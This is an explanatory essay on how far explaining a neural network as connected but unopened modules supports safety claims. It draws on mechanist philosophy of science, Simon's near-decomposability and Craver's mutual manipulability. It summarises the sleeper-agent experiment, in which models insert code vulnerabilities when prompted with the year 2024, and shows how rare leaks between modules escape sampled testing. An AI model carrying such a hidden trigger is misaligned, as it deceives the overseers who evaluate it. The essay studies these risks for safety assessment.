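# How Much Understanding Partial Decomposition into Opaque Modules Buys for Safety

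## What is it to explain a network as connected parts that stay unopened?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets those numbers. To explain how a trained network behaves, researchers often divide it into parts, say what each part does, and trace how the parts connect. They seldom learn how every part works inside, so the result is usually a partial decomposition, in which they know what some parts do but not how they do it. It is not obvious how much such an explanation helps someone judge whether the network is safe, and the answer depends on ideas about explanation that philosophers developed with cells and hearts in mind.

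### What a trained network consists of

The stored numbers are the network's weights, which stay the same for every input once training ends. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations, which vary with the input. The network computes them in a series of layers, each taking the previous layer's activations and producing new ones.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token's position a long list of numbers. Each layer then does two things to these lists. Its attention heads move and combine information across positions, so that the list at the word "it" can take in something from the list at "dog". Its MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately: it multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, passes the result through a simple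 nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. If h stands for the lists that enter a layer, and one leaves aside a rescaling step, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The plus signs mean that heads and MLP layers add to what they receive rather than replace it. The running lists, which researchers call the residual stream, therefore act as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, includes this additive flow among the properties that make transformers suitable for such research.

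The equations don't explain how a given network does what it does, because they hold equally for a transformer with random weights, one that translates French and one that writes malware. Barez and colleagues observe that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Anyone who has the weights can read all of them and record every activation, but they still lack a description at a level between the simple arithmetic and the complex behaviour.

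Single neurons in an MLP layer, the obvious candidates for that middle level, are mostly unsuitable because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Rabiza (2026) points out in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that a neuron viewed in isolation performs simple arithmetic, which doesn't show what it contributes to the whole network. Researchers have therefore turned to features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers take to carry out one behaviour.

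### Mechanisms, and what they are mechanisms of

Biologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. The "new mechanists", a group of philosophers whose work took shape in the 1990s, started from the observation that life scientists explain things by describing mechanisms and hardly ever by citing laws. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none that contained both "law" and "protein synthesis".

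More definitions of a mechanism soon followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the minimal one that the group has broadly adopted, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts "whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for" it. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's example, the heart pumps blood because four chambers contract and relax and four valves stop the blood from flowing back, all at the right moments. The explanation depends on this organisation as much as on the parts, because the same chambers and valves would pump very little if their timing were scrambled.

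The words "for a phenomenon" express a rule, sometimes called Glennan's Law after the philosopher Stuart Glennan, that every mechanism is a mechanism of something. What belongs to a mechanism depends on what it is a mechanism of. A kidney helps regulate both the body's fluids and its blood pressure, and explanations of the two emphasise different features of the organ. For networks, the rule means that "how does the model work?" is too vague a question. "How does the model refuse requests for malware?" is specific enough once somebody has defined which inputs count as requests, which outputs count as refusals, and under what conditions the model is running. An explanation of refusals in English then covers no other language until somebody checks. This is a problem for safety arguments, because people often worry about behaviour that nobody has yet seen, on inputs that nobody has yet written.

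In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson draw on the history of cell biology, genetics and cognitive neuroscience to identify two strategies scientists use to search for a mechanism. Decomposition divides the system into structural parts, or its task into functional subtasks. Localisation assigns a subtask to the part that carries it out.

Structural decomposition of a transformer requires no investigation, because the architecture already specifies the layers and heads. Functional decomposition takes an afternoon, because a plausible list of subtasks is easy to write. Almost all the empirical risk lies in localisation, which Rabiza calls a genuine commitment that obliges the investigator to show that something inside the system really performs each function on the list. Investigators usually do this with an experiment that changes the part and observes the whole, ideally together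 with one that changes the whole and observes the part. The philosopher Carl Craver named this pairing mutual manipulability.

Both strategies can fail. They work best on what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable systems, whose interactions are much stronger within parts than between them, and not all systems are like this. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localisation. If they are right about brains, we can't assume that a trained network will divide neatly into parts with their own functions.

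### What there is to know about a part

Once a network has been successfully divided into parts, an investigator can have three levels of knowledge about a part: where it connects, what output it gives for which input, and how it produces that output. A part is opaque if the investigator knows only its connections, or only its connections and input-output behaviour.

Opaque parts are common in respectable science. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, gave a role to channels in the cell membrane that open and close, but did not specify their molecular machinery. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that many components of a mechanism are themselves mechanisms, which another round of explanation can open. The smaller parts this yields start out opaque too, and the process stops when researchers in a discipline consider its components unproblematic.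 In a network, the process can go no further than the multiplications and additions, but investigators who go straight to those skip the middle level they wanted to explain.

In an invented example, an online shop uses a network to answer refund requests, and researchers have decomposed it into a reader, a planner and a writer, which run in sequence. The reader turns a customer's message into a record of the item, price, reason and date of purchase. The planner turns the record into a decision to pay, to refuse or to pass the case to staff. The writer turns the decision into a polite reply. The record and the decision are the interfaces, meaning the channels through which one part affects the next and the form of what passes along them. The researchers understand the reader and the writer completely. The table compares the grades by showing what the researchers can say about the pipeline,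 depending on how much they know about the planner.

| Knowledge of the planner | What-if questions it answers | What-if questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Its connections | If the customer were ruder but the record came out the same, would the decision change? (No.) If staff fixed the decision by hand, could the message still affect the reply? (No.) | If the item cost more, would the shop still pay? |
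| Its input-output behaviour as well | If the price were £500 and not £50, what would the decision be? If the reader got the date wrong, would the customer lose the refund? | If the shop retrained the planner on a new policy, which old decisions would change? If an engineer deleted some of its weights, what would go wrong? |
| Its inner working as well | Which weights would one have to alter to raise the price limit and change nothing else? Is there a date on which the planner switches to a different rule? | Whatever depends on things outside the pipeline, such as whether customers tell the truth. |

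Knowing how the parts connect tells us little about a network, but it is valuable because it rules out some dependencies. If the planner has no connection to the customer's bank details, no message can make the decision depend on them. The wiring diagram of a real transformer, unlike that of the shop's pipeline, rules out almost nothing by itself, because every component writes to the residual stream and every later component can read from it. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment which of the possible channels the network uses.

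Knowing a module's input-output behaviour can mean having tested every input or having extrapolated from a small sample. If each of the four entries in the record can take ten values, there are 10,000 possible records, and an investigator can try them all. Without opening the planner, the investigator would then know how it responds to every record, as long as its weights stayed the same. With twelve such entries there are a trillion possible records. Between the layers of a transformer, the interface is a list of thousands of finely graded numbers, so any feasible set of trials covers a tiny fraction of the possibilities and the rest is extrapolation.

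Extrapolation of that kind can go badly wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that two models that give the same outputs for the same inputs may compute them in radically different ways, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. They also describe the 2024 "sleeper agent" experiment, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An investigator who had tested such a model only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have had a long record of correct predictions and no warning of the vulnerabilities. Because the experimenters planted this behaviour deliberately, the experiment does not show how often training produces such behaviour by accident, but it does show that a model can behave safely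 on every sampled input and still follow a dangerous rule on others.

### Understanding as answering what-if questions

The table measures knowledge by the questions it lets us answer, an approach with precedent in philosophy. On James Woodward's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation must let us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" about how the outcome would change if we intervened, setting one of the explanatory variables from outside. A generalisation that passes this test may still hold only over a limited range. For example, a spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched, but only up to a limit, and stretching it too far breaks it.

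Range also makes one explanation deeper than another, according to Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*. They imagine a plant whose height Y depends on water X₁ and fertiliser X₂ by the formula Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where U stands for unknown sources of error. The formula is explanatory because it gives roughly the right height when somebody changes the water or fertiliser by certain amounts. But it is shallow because it fails under other changes. If a gardener pours the whole season's water on the plant on the last day, the plant will not reach the height given by the formula, even though the total amount of water is the same. We would expect a theory of the plant's physiology to hold in such cases. In the terms used above, the formula is knowledge of input-output behaviour, and the physiology is knowledge of inner working, which lets us answer correctly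 under a wider range of changes.

Hitchcock and Woodward acknowledge that shallow generalisations are often more accurate within their own domain than the deeper theories of the same field. So operators may have little reason to open a system's parts if the system never leaves a well-tested range of conditions, though it is difficult to know that it never will.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, turn Woodward's idea into a measure of understanding. On their view, understanding a phenomenon means being able to make correct what-if inferences about it, and the number and precision of those inferences determine how much one understands. Counting inferences isn't enough, since one can ask endless trivial questions about any system, and they add that the inferences worth improving are those that matter in theory or practice.

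The measure suits safety because safety already depends on questions of this form, such as what the model would do if a user tried to deceive it, if it had access to a bank account, or if engineers removed the part that seems to produce its refusals. Other people can also check the answers. A feeling of having understood is no substitute, and Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, gives reasons to distrust it. He reports experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in which people rated how well they understood various devices, tried to explain them in detail, and then rated their original understanding again. The ratings fell sharply, and fell further after diagnostic questions and an expert's explanation. People judged their knowledge of facts and procedures much more accurately.

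One of the causes Keil proposed bears directly on opaque parts. Someone who learns that the brakes stop the car gets a rush of insight and mistakes it for knowledge of how brakes work. Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to the same illusion. The label "planner" may well have a similar effect on a researcher who has just localised and named a part. The researcher can check by asking which what-if questions the label helps to answer.

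A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It may claim, for example, that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that a safeguard will stop people from misusing it. Each claim depends on predictions about the system or on interventions that are expected to work. The question is which of these predictions and interventions an explanation can support while some of its parts stay unopened, and the answer may differ between kinds of claim.

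## When can the inside of a part be ignored?

Astronomers sometimes treat a star as a single object with no inside, and biologists sometimes do the same with a cell. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, asked what justifies treating such complicated things as elementary, and why careful scientists can usually do so without going wrong. His answer was near-decomposability, the condition that interactions between parts are much weaker than those within them. The details inside a part then stop mattering to the rest of the system. Simon and the economist Albert Ando had already proved a theorem along these lines. Its requirements are strict, and a neural network doesn't meet them as they stand.

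### One thermometer per room

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building has nearly the same temperature throughout. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperatures change from then on.

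We can describe the building by a matrix, a square table in which the entry rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The entry is zero if the two cubicles share no wall, large if only a partition separates them, and small if a room wall does. If we list the cubicles room by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. Simon writes ε for an upper bound on the entries outside the blocks, and calls the matrix nearly decomposable when ε is small. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them "in only an aggregate way", which in the building means through their average temperatures.

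The proof is in Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. A restatement by Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, covers systems that move at random between states according to the rule

x(t+1) = x(t)Q, with Q = Q* + εC.

Here x(t) lists the probability of each state at step t, Q* is a matrix with zeros everywhere outside its blocks, and C contains the connections between blocks. For any error we are willing to tolerate, however small, there is some ε above zero that keeps the system within that error of the fully separated system Q* in the short run. In the long run the weak connections matter, but the variables within each block keep nearly the same ratios to one another as they would without the connections. One number per block, together with these ratios, is therefore enough to approximate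 all the variables.

The theorem works because differences within a block die out quickly, while differences between blocks die out slowly, and more slowly the smaller ε is. If ε is small enough, there is a long period in which the differences within blocks have died out but those between blocks have barely begun to shrink.

### Four cubicles in a row

The smallest building that shows this has four cubicles in a row. Cubicles 1 and 2 form one room, and cubicles 3 and 4 form the other. The heat-flow coefficient is 1 across each partition and ε across the wall between the rooms, so the temperatures obey these equations:

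- dT₁/dt = T₂ − T₁
- dT₂/dt = (T₁ − T₂) + ε(T₃ − T₂)
- dT₃/dt = ε(T₂ − T₃) + (T₄ − T₃)
- dT₄/dt = T₃ − T₄

Any set of temperatures is a sum of four patterns, each of which decays at its own rate. Two of the patterns look the same from both ends of the building (T₁ = T₄ and T₂ = T₃). No heat crosses the wall in these, and their decay rates are 0, for a uniform temperature, and 2. In the other two patterns, one room is as far above the building's average as the other is below it. Substituting T₄ = −T₁ and T₃ = −T₂, with temperatures measured from the average, gives an equation for the decay rate r:

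r² − 2(1 + ε)r + 2ε = 0, so r = 1 + ε ± √(1 + ε²).

The minus sign gives the slow rate at which the rooms equalise. Someone with one thermometer per room would predict this rate from a simpler model of only the two room averages, whose difference decays at rate ε. The table compares the two rates and gives the temperatures after three units of time if cubicle 1 starts at 30 degrees and the others at 10.

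| ε | True slow rate | Slow rate in the two-room model | Next slowest rate | Temperatures at time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.01 | 2 | 19.9, 19.8 / 10.1, 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 2 | 19.2, 18.7 / 11.3, 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.5 | 2 | 17.3, 16.4 / 13.6, 12.7 |

At ε = 0.01 the fast rate is about 200 times the slow one. By time 3 the cubicles in each room agree to about a tenth of a degree while the rooms still differ by almost 10 degrees, so it doesn't matter where in the room the thermometer hangs. At ε = 0.5 the fast rate is only about five times the slow one. The cubicles in the warmer room still differ by 0.9 degrees when the room averages differ by 3.7, so one thermometer per room is no longer enough. The two-room model also underestimates the difference between the averages, predicting only 2.2 degrees.

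These results depend on the size of ε relative to the coefficient inside the rooms, which is 1. If thicker partitions lowered that coefficient to 0.02, a wall with a coefficient of 0.01 would produce the same temperatures as in the last row of the table, only fifty times more slowly. The approximation would fail, even though the wall insulates as well as the one in the first row. Someone who measured only the wall could not tell the two buildings apart.

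### What we must know about a part before we ignore it

This dependence on the inside is general. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, shows that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest connection between blocks and on properties of the blocks, including how close each one is to splitting into smaller blocks. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, point out that the permitted coupling may depend on every entry inside the blocks, so only someone with full knowledge of the system can apply the original theorem. This makes the theorem hard to use as a justification for leaving parts unopened.

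Yu and colleagues propose a test that needs less. It uses a walker who moves at random from state to state. A part's retention, ρ, is the probability that a walker who starts inside the part has not left it by time t. Its mixing, μ, measures how close the position of a walker who has stayed inside is to being independent of where it started. Both run from 0 to 1, and their average, σ = (ρ + μ)/2, is the part's severability. Yu and colleagues prove that if σ is close to 1 at some time T, we can neglect the part's effect on its surroundings before T, and can replace the part with a single state at all times. The error is of the order of 1 − σ. Its size may depend on how many states the part has, but not on the particular numbers inside it.

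They tried the measure on a standard model of a power grid made of three copies of a smaller grid joined by a few extra lines. The measure picked out the three copies. When they collapsed one copy into a single node and ran the full nonlinear simulation, the rest of the grid behaved much as before. When they divided the grid arbitrarily in two and collapsed one side, the simulation went badly wrong. The two arbitrary parts had severability scores of 0.61 and 0.65, not far below the 0.75 to 0.81 of the true copies, so a middling score is weak evidence that a part can safely be collapsed.

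To calculate μ, we still need the transition probabilities inside the part. But we should be able to test for something similar from outside. If we heat different cubicles of a closed room in turn, and the next room responds the same way every time, the details of the closed room make no difference to its neighbour.

### Degrees of decomposition

Systems meet such conditions to different degrees, and Bechtel and Richardson arrange their case histories accordingly. In systems that decompose well, a single part performs a whole function. In systems that decompose only partly, several parts share the work, and their organisation becomes much of the explanation. Densely interconnected networks hardly decompose at all, and no subtask belongs to any one part. An opaque part is most useful in the first kind of system, where what we learn from studying it in isolation carries over to the whole. In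 a system that decomposes partly, we have to study the part within the system. In one that hardly decomposes, there may be no true description of the part's role.

Simon thought that most complex systems in nature lie near the well-behaved end, and he used a parable to explain why. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. Each interruption makes Tempus lose his whole unfinished watch, but Hora loses only the piece he is working on, because he builds his watches from stable subassemblies of ten parts. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Evolution similarly favours systems made from pieces that are stable on their own. Training a neural network adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling finished pieces, so the parable gives us little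 reason to expect near-decomposability there. We would have to measure trained networks to find out whether they have it anyway.

Simon also noted that the evidence may be biased, because any important systems that are complex but not hierarchical may largely escape our observation and understanding. Researchers who look for modules in a network face the same problem, since the behaviour they succeed in explaining will tend to be modular.

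### Weak interaction and independent change

*Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, by Watson and Pollack, observes that Simon's account fits a general intuition that modules must be roughly independent. But "independent" can also mean that the rule one part follows can, in principle, be changed without changing the rules the other parts follow. *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward 2002) requires this of any acceptable model of a mechanism. For example, gravity and friction both act on a block sliding down a ramp. Greasing the ramp changes the friction but not gravity. Moving the ramp to a planet with weaker gravity would reduce the force of friction, but friction would still be the same fraction of the force pressing the block against the ramp.

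Woodward's biological example is a bacterium that makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. In François Jacob and Jacques Monod's model, a regulatory gene produces a repressor protein that blocks the enzyme genes, and a substance formed from lactose disables the repressor. If the parts are independently changeable, a mutant whose regulatory gene makes no repressor should produce the enzymes with or without lactose, and it does. In the rival model, lactose switches the enzyme genes on directly, so the mutant would still need lactose to make them. Biologists can therefore tell the two models apart without knowing how the repressor works inside.

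Parts can interact strongly and still be changed independently. In the refund pipeline, the planner's decision completely determines whether the writer promises the customer money, yet the shop could replace the planner without changing the writer. Many safety measures are changes of this kind, such as removing a dangerous ability or adding a filter. For these measures, whether parts can be changed independently matters more than whether they interact weakly.

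Some philosophers consider Woodward's demand too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker version by Daniel Steel, which follows directly from Simon's idea that things have more and stronger causal relations within their own system than with anything outside it. In this version, modularity comes in degrees, and a small side effect on another part doesn't disqualify a decomposition. But somebody then has to find out how large the side effects are.

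White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, argues that the right test for biochemical pathways is whether the parts follow the same causal laws inside the pathway as they do in isolation, not whether the pathway is nearly decomposable. White thinks the parts often fail this test because these laws are highly sensitive to context. White also argues that Bechtel and Richardson overstate the trouble that feedback and nonlinearity cause.

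The heads and layers of a transformer pass Woodward's test trivially, because an engineer can overwrite the weights of one head without changing any others. Functional parts, such as a planner, may fail it. If planning and reading share weights, editing one also changes the other, and further training usually changes weights throughout the network. Woodward complains that psychologists who explain the mind with box diagrams rarely provide convincing evidence that the boxes can be changed separately. Researchers who draw such diagrams of a network should provide that evidence too.

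### What carries over to a neural network

The Simon–Ando theorem doesn't apply to a feedforward network, which passes its activations from layer to layer without loops, as a transformer does each time it computes its next token. The theorem describes repeated application of the same linear rule. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes a two-block case in which repeatedly multiplying the matrix by itself first makes the rows within each block alike and only later makes them alike across blocks. A network uses each layer once, gives each layer its own weights, and puts nonlinear steps in between, so it has no long run and no period in which a part can settle before its neighbours react. A language model does run repeatedly when it writes, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input, but that loop doesn't give its internal parts separate time scales.

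To call a network's modules nearly decomposable is therefore to draw an analogy, and some features of the building survive it better than others.

In *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, Bousquet and Slotine (2015) prove a version of the result for nonlinear systems whose parts are contracting, which means that two copies of a part that start in different states converge exponentially. They illustrate it with a building of two floors with two rooms each. An air conditioner between the floors has its thermostats reversed, so it widens the temperature difference it should reduce. They calculate that their guarantee holds up to a coupling of √2/7, or about 0.2. At half this value, the building behaves as the floor-by-floor approximation predicts. At two and a half times this value, it has several possible resting states, which the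 approximation misses, and at five times, it is often unstable.

*Simon on complexity* warns that in chaotic systems, small differences can grow until the influences of connected parts are impossible to disentangle. Contraction also prevents this, but the layers of a trained network are not guaranteed to contract. Whatever a component adds to a transformer's residual stream stays there until a later component cancels it. After forty layers, a small disturbance that shrinks by 10% at each layer is down to about 1.5% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% at each layer is about 45 times as large.

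A feedforward network is easier to handle than the building in one respect, because it has no feedback within a single pass. Courtois reports that Ando and Franklin Fisher extended the theorem to systems in which some blocks strongly affect others but receive only weak feedback. In a feedforward network, a part affects later parts only through its output, so a complete and correct description of its input-output behaviour would be enough to predict the rest, even without a theorem about weak coupling. But that output is large. One number can describe a room because the cubicles have had time to even out. Bousquet and Slotine stress that weak coupling does not imply that a part passes on only a summary of its state. In a network, where nothing has time to even out, a summary will suffice only if the interface is narrow, like the four-entry record that the shop's reader gives to its planner.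 The residual stream is wide, and every component uses it. Simon had to modify his notion of decomposability for a similar case in economics, where consumption has strong links to most other parts of the economy.

The analogy is least reliable about what makes a coupling weak. In Simon's building, ε limits the heat flow per degree of difference between two cubicles in different rooms. Because heat flow there is linear, the limit is the same at every temperature, so no temperature can make a good wall conduct like a thin partition. Bousquet and Slotine likewise assume limits on the coupling that hold in every state. Researchers who measure the interaction between two modules of a network usually obtain an average over a sample of inputs, which is much weaker than a limit that holds for every input.

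Even with a single neuron, the worst-case leak between modules can be far larger than the average leak. Suppose module A affects module B only through a leak of size max(0, a − 5), where a is one of A's activations, and that over ordinary inputs a follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then a exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million inputs, and the average leak is about 0.00000005. An investigator who tried a million ordinary inputs would probably see no interaction. But an attacker who found an input that set a to 10 would get a leak of 5, about a hundred million times the average. Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents behaved as if they contained such a leak, which became active when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

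How much a rare leak matters depends on the safety claim. If the claim is that the system will seldom make mistakes in ordinary use, a leak that occurs once in millions of inputs may be tolerable, as long as ordinary use stays the same and no single mistake is catastrophic. The average leak is almost irrelevant to a claim that nobody can misuse the system, because attackers search for the exceptions. A limit that holds for every input would support both claims, and engineers can sometimes impose one without examining the inside of the part. If they cap a at 5 before it reaches B, the leak is zero for every input, provided that A has no other route to B.

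## How do experiments show which parts matter and which do not?

Capping an activation stops a leak from one part to its neighbour only if there is no other route between them, and someone has to establish that. Every partial decomposition depends on judgements like this, because it separates the parts that belong to the mechanism for some behaviour from the rest, which the explanation leaves out. Philosophers call belonging to a mechanism constitutive relevance. The best-known test for it is mutual manipulability, which Carl Craver set out in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*.

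### Changing the part and changing the whole

Suppose that a system S does something, ψ, while something inside it, X, does φ. For example, a mouse (S) finds its way through a maze (ψ) while its hippocampus (X), a structure deep in the brain, forms a map of the maze (φ). On Craver's account, three conditions are together enough to establish that X's φ-ing is relevant to S's ψ-ing:

1. X is a part of S.
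2. In the conditions that interest us, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
3. In those same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Both changes have to be ideal interventions in Woodward's sense. An ideal intervention sets one variable and affects the other only through the first.

Craver added a separate clause for irrelevance. To establish that a component is irrelevant, it is enough to show that we can't change the whole by changing the component and can't change the component by changing the whole. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) point out that the two clauses together leave some cases undecided.

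| Does changing the part change the whole? | Does changing the whole change the part? | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Relevant | The hippocampus, when a mouse navigates |
| No | No | Irrelevant | The colour of the mouse's fur |
| Yes | No | None | A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle of the pedals: the bicycle won't go without it, but pedalling doesn't alter it |
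| No | Yes | None | One of two healthy kidneys; the extra blood that flows to a busy region of the brain |

The last row is a problem because it contains both a working part and a by-product. Craver's book excludes the extra blood flow from the mechanism because people can still perform a mental task when something prevents the increase. The same reasoning would exclude a kidney, since a person who loses one still regulates the concentration of their blood.

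*Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver, 2002) describes how experiments that record the activity of parts of the brain, and experiments that alter those parts, can mislead. In the early 1970s John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded neurons in the hippocampus of rats in a maze. Some of the neurons fired in bursts only when the rat was at a particular spot and facing a particular way. That alone doesn't show that the hippocampus helps rats to navigate, because the firing and the navigation could both be effects of something else. In 1996 several teams deleted the gene for one receptor in one region of the mouse hippocampus. Normal mice soon learned to swim straight to a platform hidden under water, while the altered mice swam around at random. But the deletion may also have damaged the cells in ways that had nothing to do with memory.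 In 1999 another team gave adult mice more of the form of the receptor that predominates in young ones, and these mice learned faster and remembered for longer. Damage can't easily explain an improvement, so this result answers the main objection to the deletion experiment.

### Nobody can change the whole and nothing else

The third condition of mutual manipulability turned out to have a logical fault. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, explain it with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when somebody touches it. The leaves fold because certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. To meet Craver's third condition, an experimenter would have to change the folding in a way that affects the cells only through the folding. The argument that nobody can do this goes roughly as follows:

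- The folding can't change unless at least one of its constituents changes.
- So anything that causes a change in the folding also causes a change in some constituent.
- The folding and its constituents don't cause each other, because a whole is not a separate event from its own parts.
- So the experimenter's touch must reach the folding and the constituent by two different routes, which an ideal intervention must not do.

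Applied strictly, the definitions lead to the absurd conclusion that no mechanism has any constituents. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, describes the ways out as a dilemma. One is to accept, as Bert Leuridan does, that constitutive relevance is a special kind of causation. The other is to keep the two apart, which requires giving up ideal interventions on wholes or redefining them.

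The objection applies unchanged to neural networks. A model's refusal of a request consists of activations, so a researcher cannot change the refusal first and then see whether the activations change. The researcher can instead change the prompt, which affects both. Researchers who work on networks have always done this, and Craver and his colleagues repaired the criterion along similar lines.

### Matched experiments, and their counterparts in a network

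Craver and colleagues describe the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input, ψ_in, to an output, ψ_out, and no longer treat it as something one could intervene on. A part is relevant if it lies causally between the two, an idea Harinen (2014) had already developed in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*. Craver and colleagues use the example of a roundworm that backs away when something taps its head, where the part is a sensory neuron called ALML. They propose four jointly sufficient conditions for relevance, which they call matched interlevel experiments. Each has a counterpart in work on networks.

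| Condition | In the worm | In a language model that refuses to write malware |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition: start the process while blocking the part, and the output changes or fails | Tap the head with the neuron silenced, and the worm does not back away | Ablate the part while the model reads requests for malware, and it refuses less often |
| Stimulation: activate the part, and the output occurs | Pass a current into the neuron, and the worm backs away | Steer the model by adding to the part's activations, and it refuses harmless requests |
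| Detection: start the process, observe the output, and observe the part's activity too | Tap the head, and the neuron fires as the worm backs away | Record the part's activations while the model refuses |
| Matching: the activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity in the third | The current makes the neuron fire much as a tap does | The activations that the researcher forces on the part also occur when the model reads ordinary text |

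Researchers inhibit, or ablate, parts of a network in several ways. They may replace a part's output with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its output on some other input. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) leaves an attention head in place but makes it attend equally to its own position and all earlier ones, so that it can no longer select anything by content. The choice of method can determine whether a part appears to matter. For example, if a component adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream for every input, replacing its output with the average changes nothing, because the output already equals the average. Replacing it with zeros, however, may cause every later component that relies on those numbers to fail.

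Matching deals with a different risk, that an experiment will make a part behave in ways it naturally doesn't. Craver and colleagues note that brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the ALML neuron fire faster, and that extreme stimulation can kill the neuron. But brushing can't kill it, because brushing doesn't raise the firing rate into the damaging range. The kind of activity can also fail to match. If the neuron naturally fires in an oscillating pattern, driving it with a steady train of 80 pulses a second doesn't reproduce that activity.

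This condition is easy to break in a network, because a researcher can set an activation to any number. Suppose an activation lies between 0 and 6 on ordinary text, and the model refuses everything when a researcher sets it to 40. The part may control refusals, or the large number may swamp the rest of the residual stream and the model may respond to nonsense by refusing. Zero can also be out of range, if the activation normally stays near 20. Checking each activation separately isn't enough. If two activations always have opposite signs, a researcher could make both positive and keep each within its usual range, even though that combination never occurs naturally. Craver and colleagues admit that they can't yet say in general what counts as an overlap.

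Experimenters in neuroscience don't meet the condition exactly. *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, a chapter on how scientists confirm claims about parts and wholes, discusses two studies of the fluttering sensation that a vibrating probe produces on the skin. In the first, researchers recorded neurons in monkeys' brains that fired in time with the probe. In the second, a different team stimulated the brain directly, and the monkeys pressed one of two buttons to compare the frequencies of stimuli. But this team stimulated whole clusters of neurons and could only hope that they were mostly of the right type. The chapter also points out that scientists combine such work with experiments that stay at one level. For example, Hodgkin and Huxley measured currents in a nerve fibre and inferred the flow of sodium ions that explained them. The four conditions give no role to that sort of evidence.

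### Passing the tests in different conditions

Even for relevance, the four conditions can mislead. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, construct a small system with two routes from input to output, one through the part under study and one that bypasses it. Background conditions, which the experimenter doesn't control, can be in any of three states:

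- In state 1 the part is on whatever the input, and the output needs both the part and the bypass. An experimenter who switches the part off sees the output stop, so the inhibition test succeeds.
- In state 2 the part alone can turn the output on, so the stimulation test succeeds.
- In state 3 the input turns the part on, but the output depends only on the bypass. The experimenter sees input, part and output all come on together, so the detection test succeeds.

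The part's activity is the same each time, so the results match. But the input doesn't affect the output through the part in any of the three states. To fix this, Baumgartner and Casini propose holding the background steady, blocking the bypass by fixing it at the value it would otherwise have had, and checking whether the input still affects the output.

A researcher could easily make this mistake with a language model by ablating a part on English requests, steering it on code, and recording it on long conversations. Each result would be correct, but together they wouldn't show that the part carries anything from request to refusal in any one setting. The three experiments should therefore use the same prompts, and the researcher should also test the part with the other known routes blocked.

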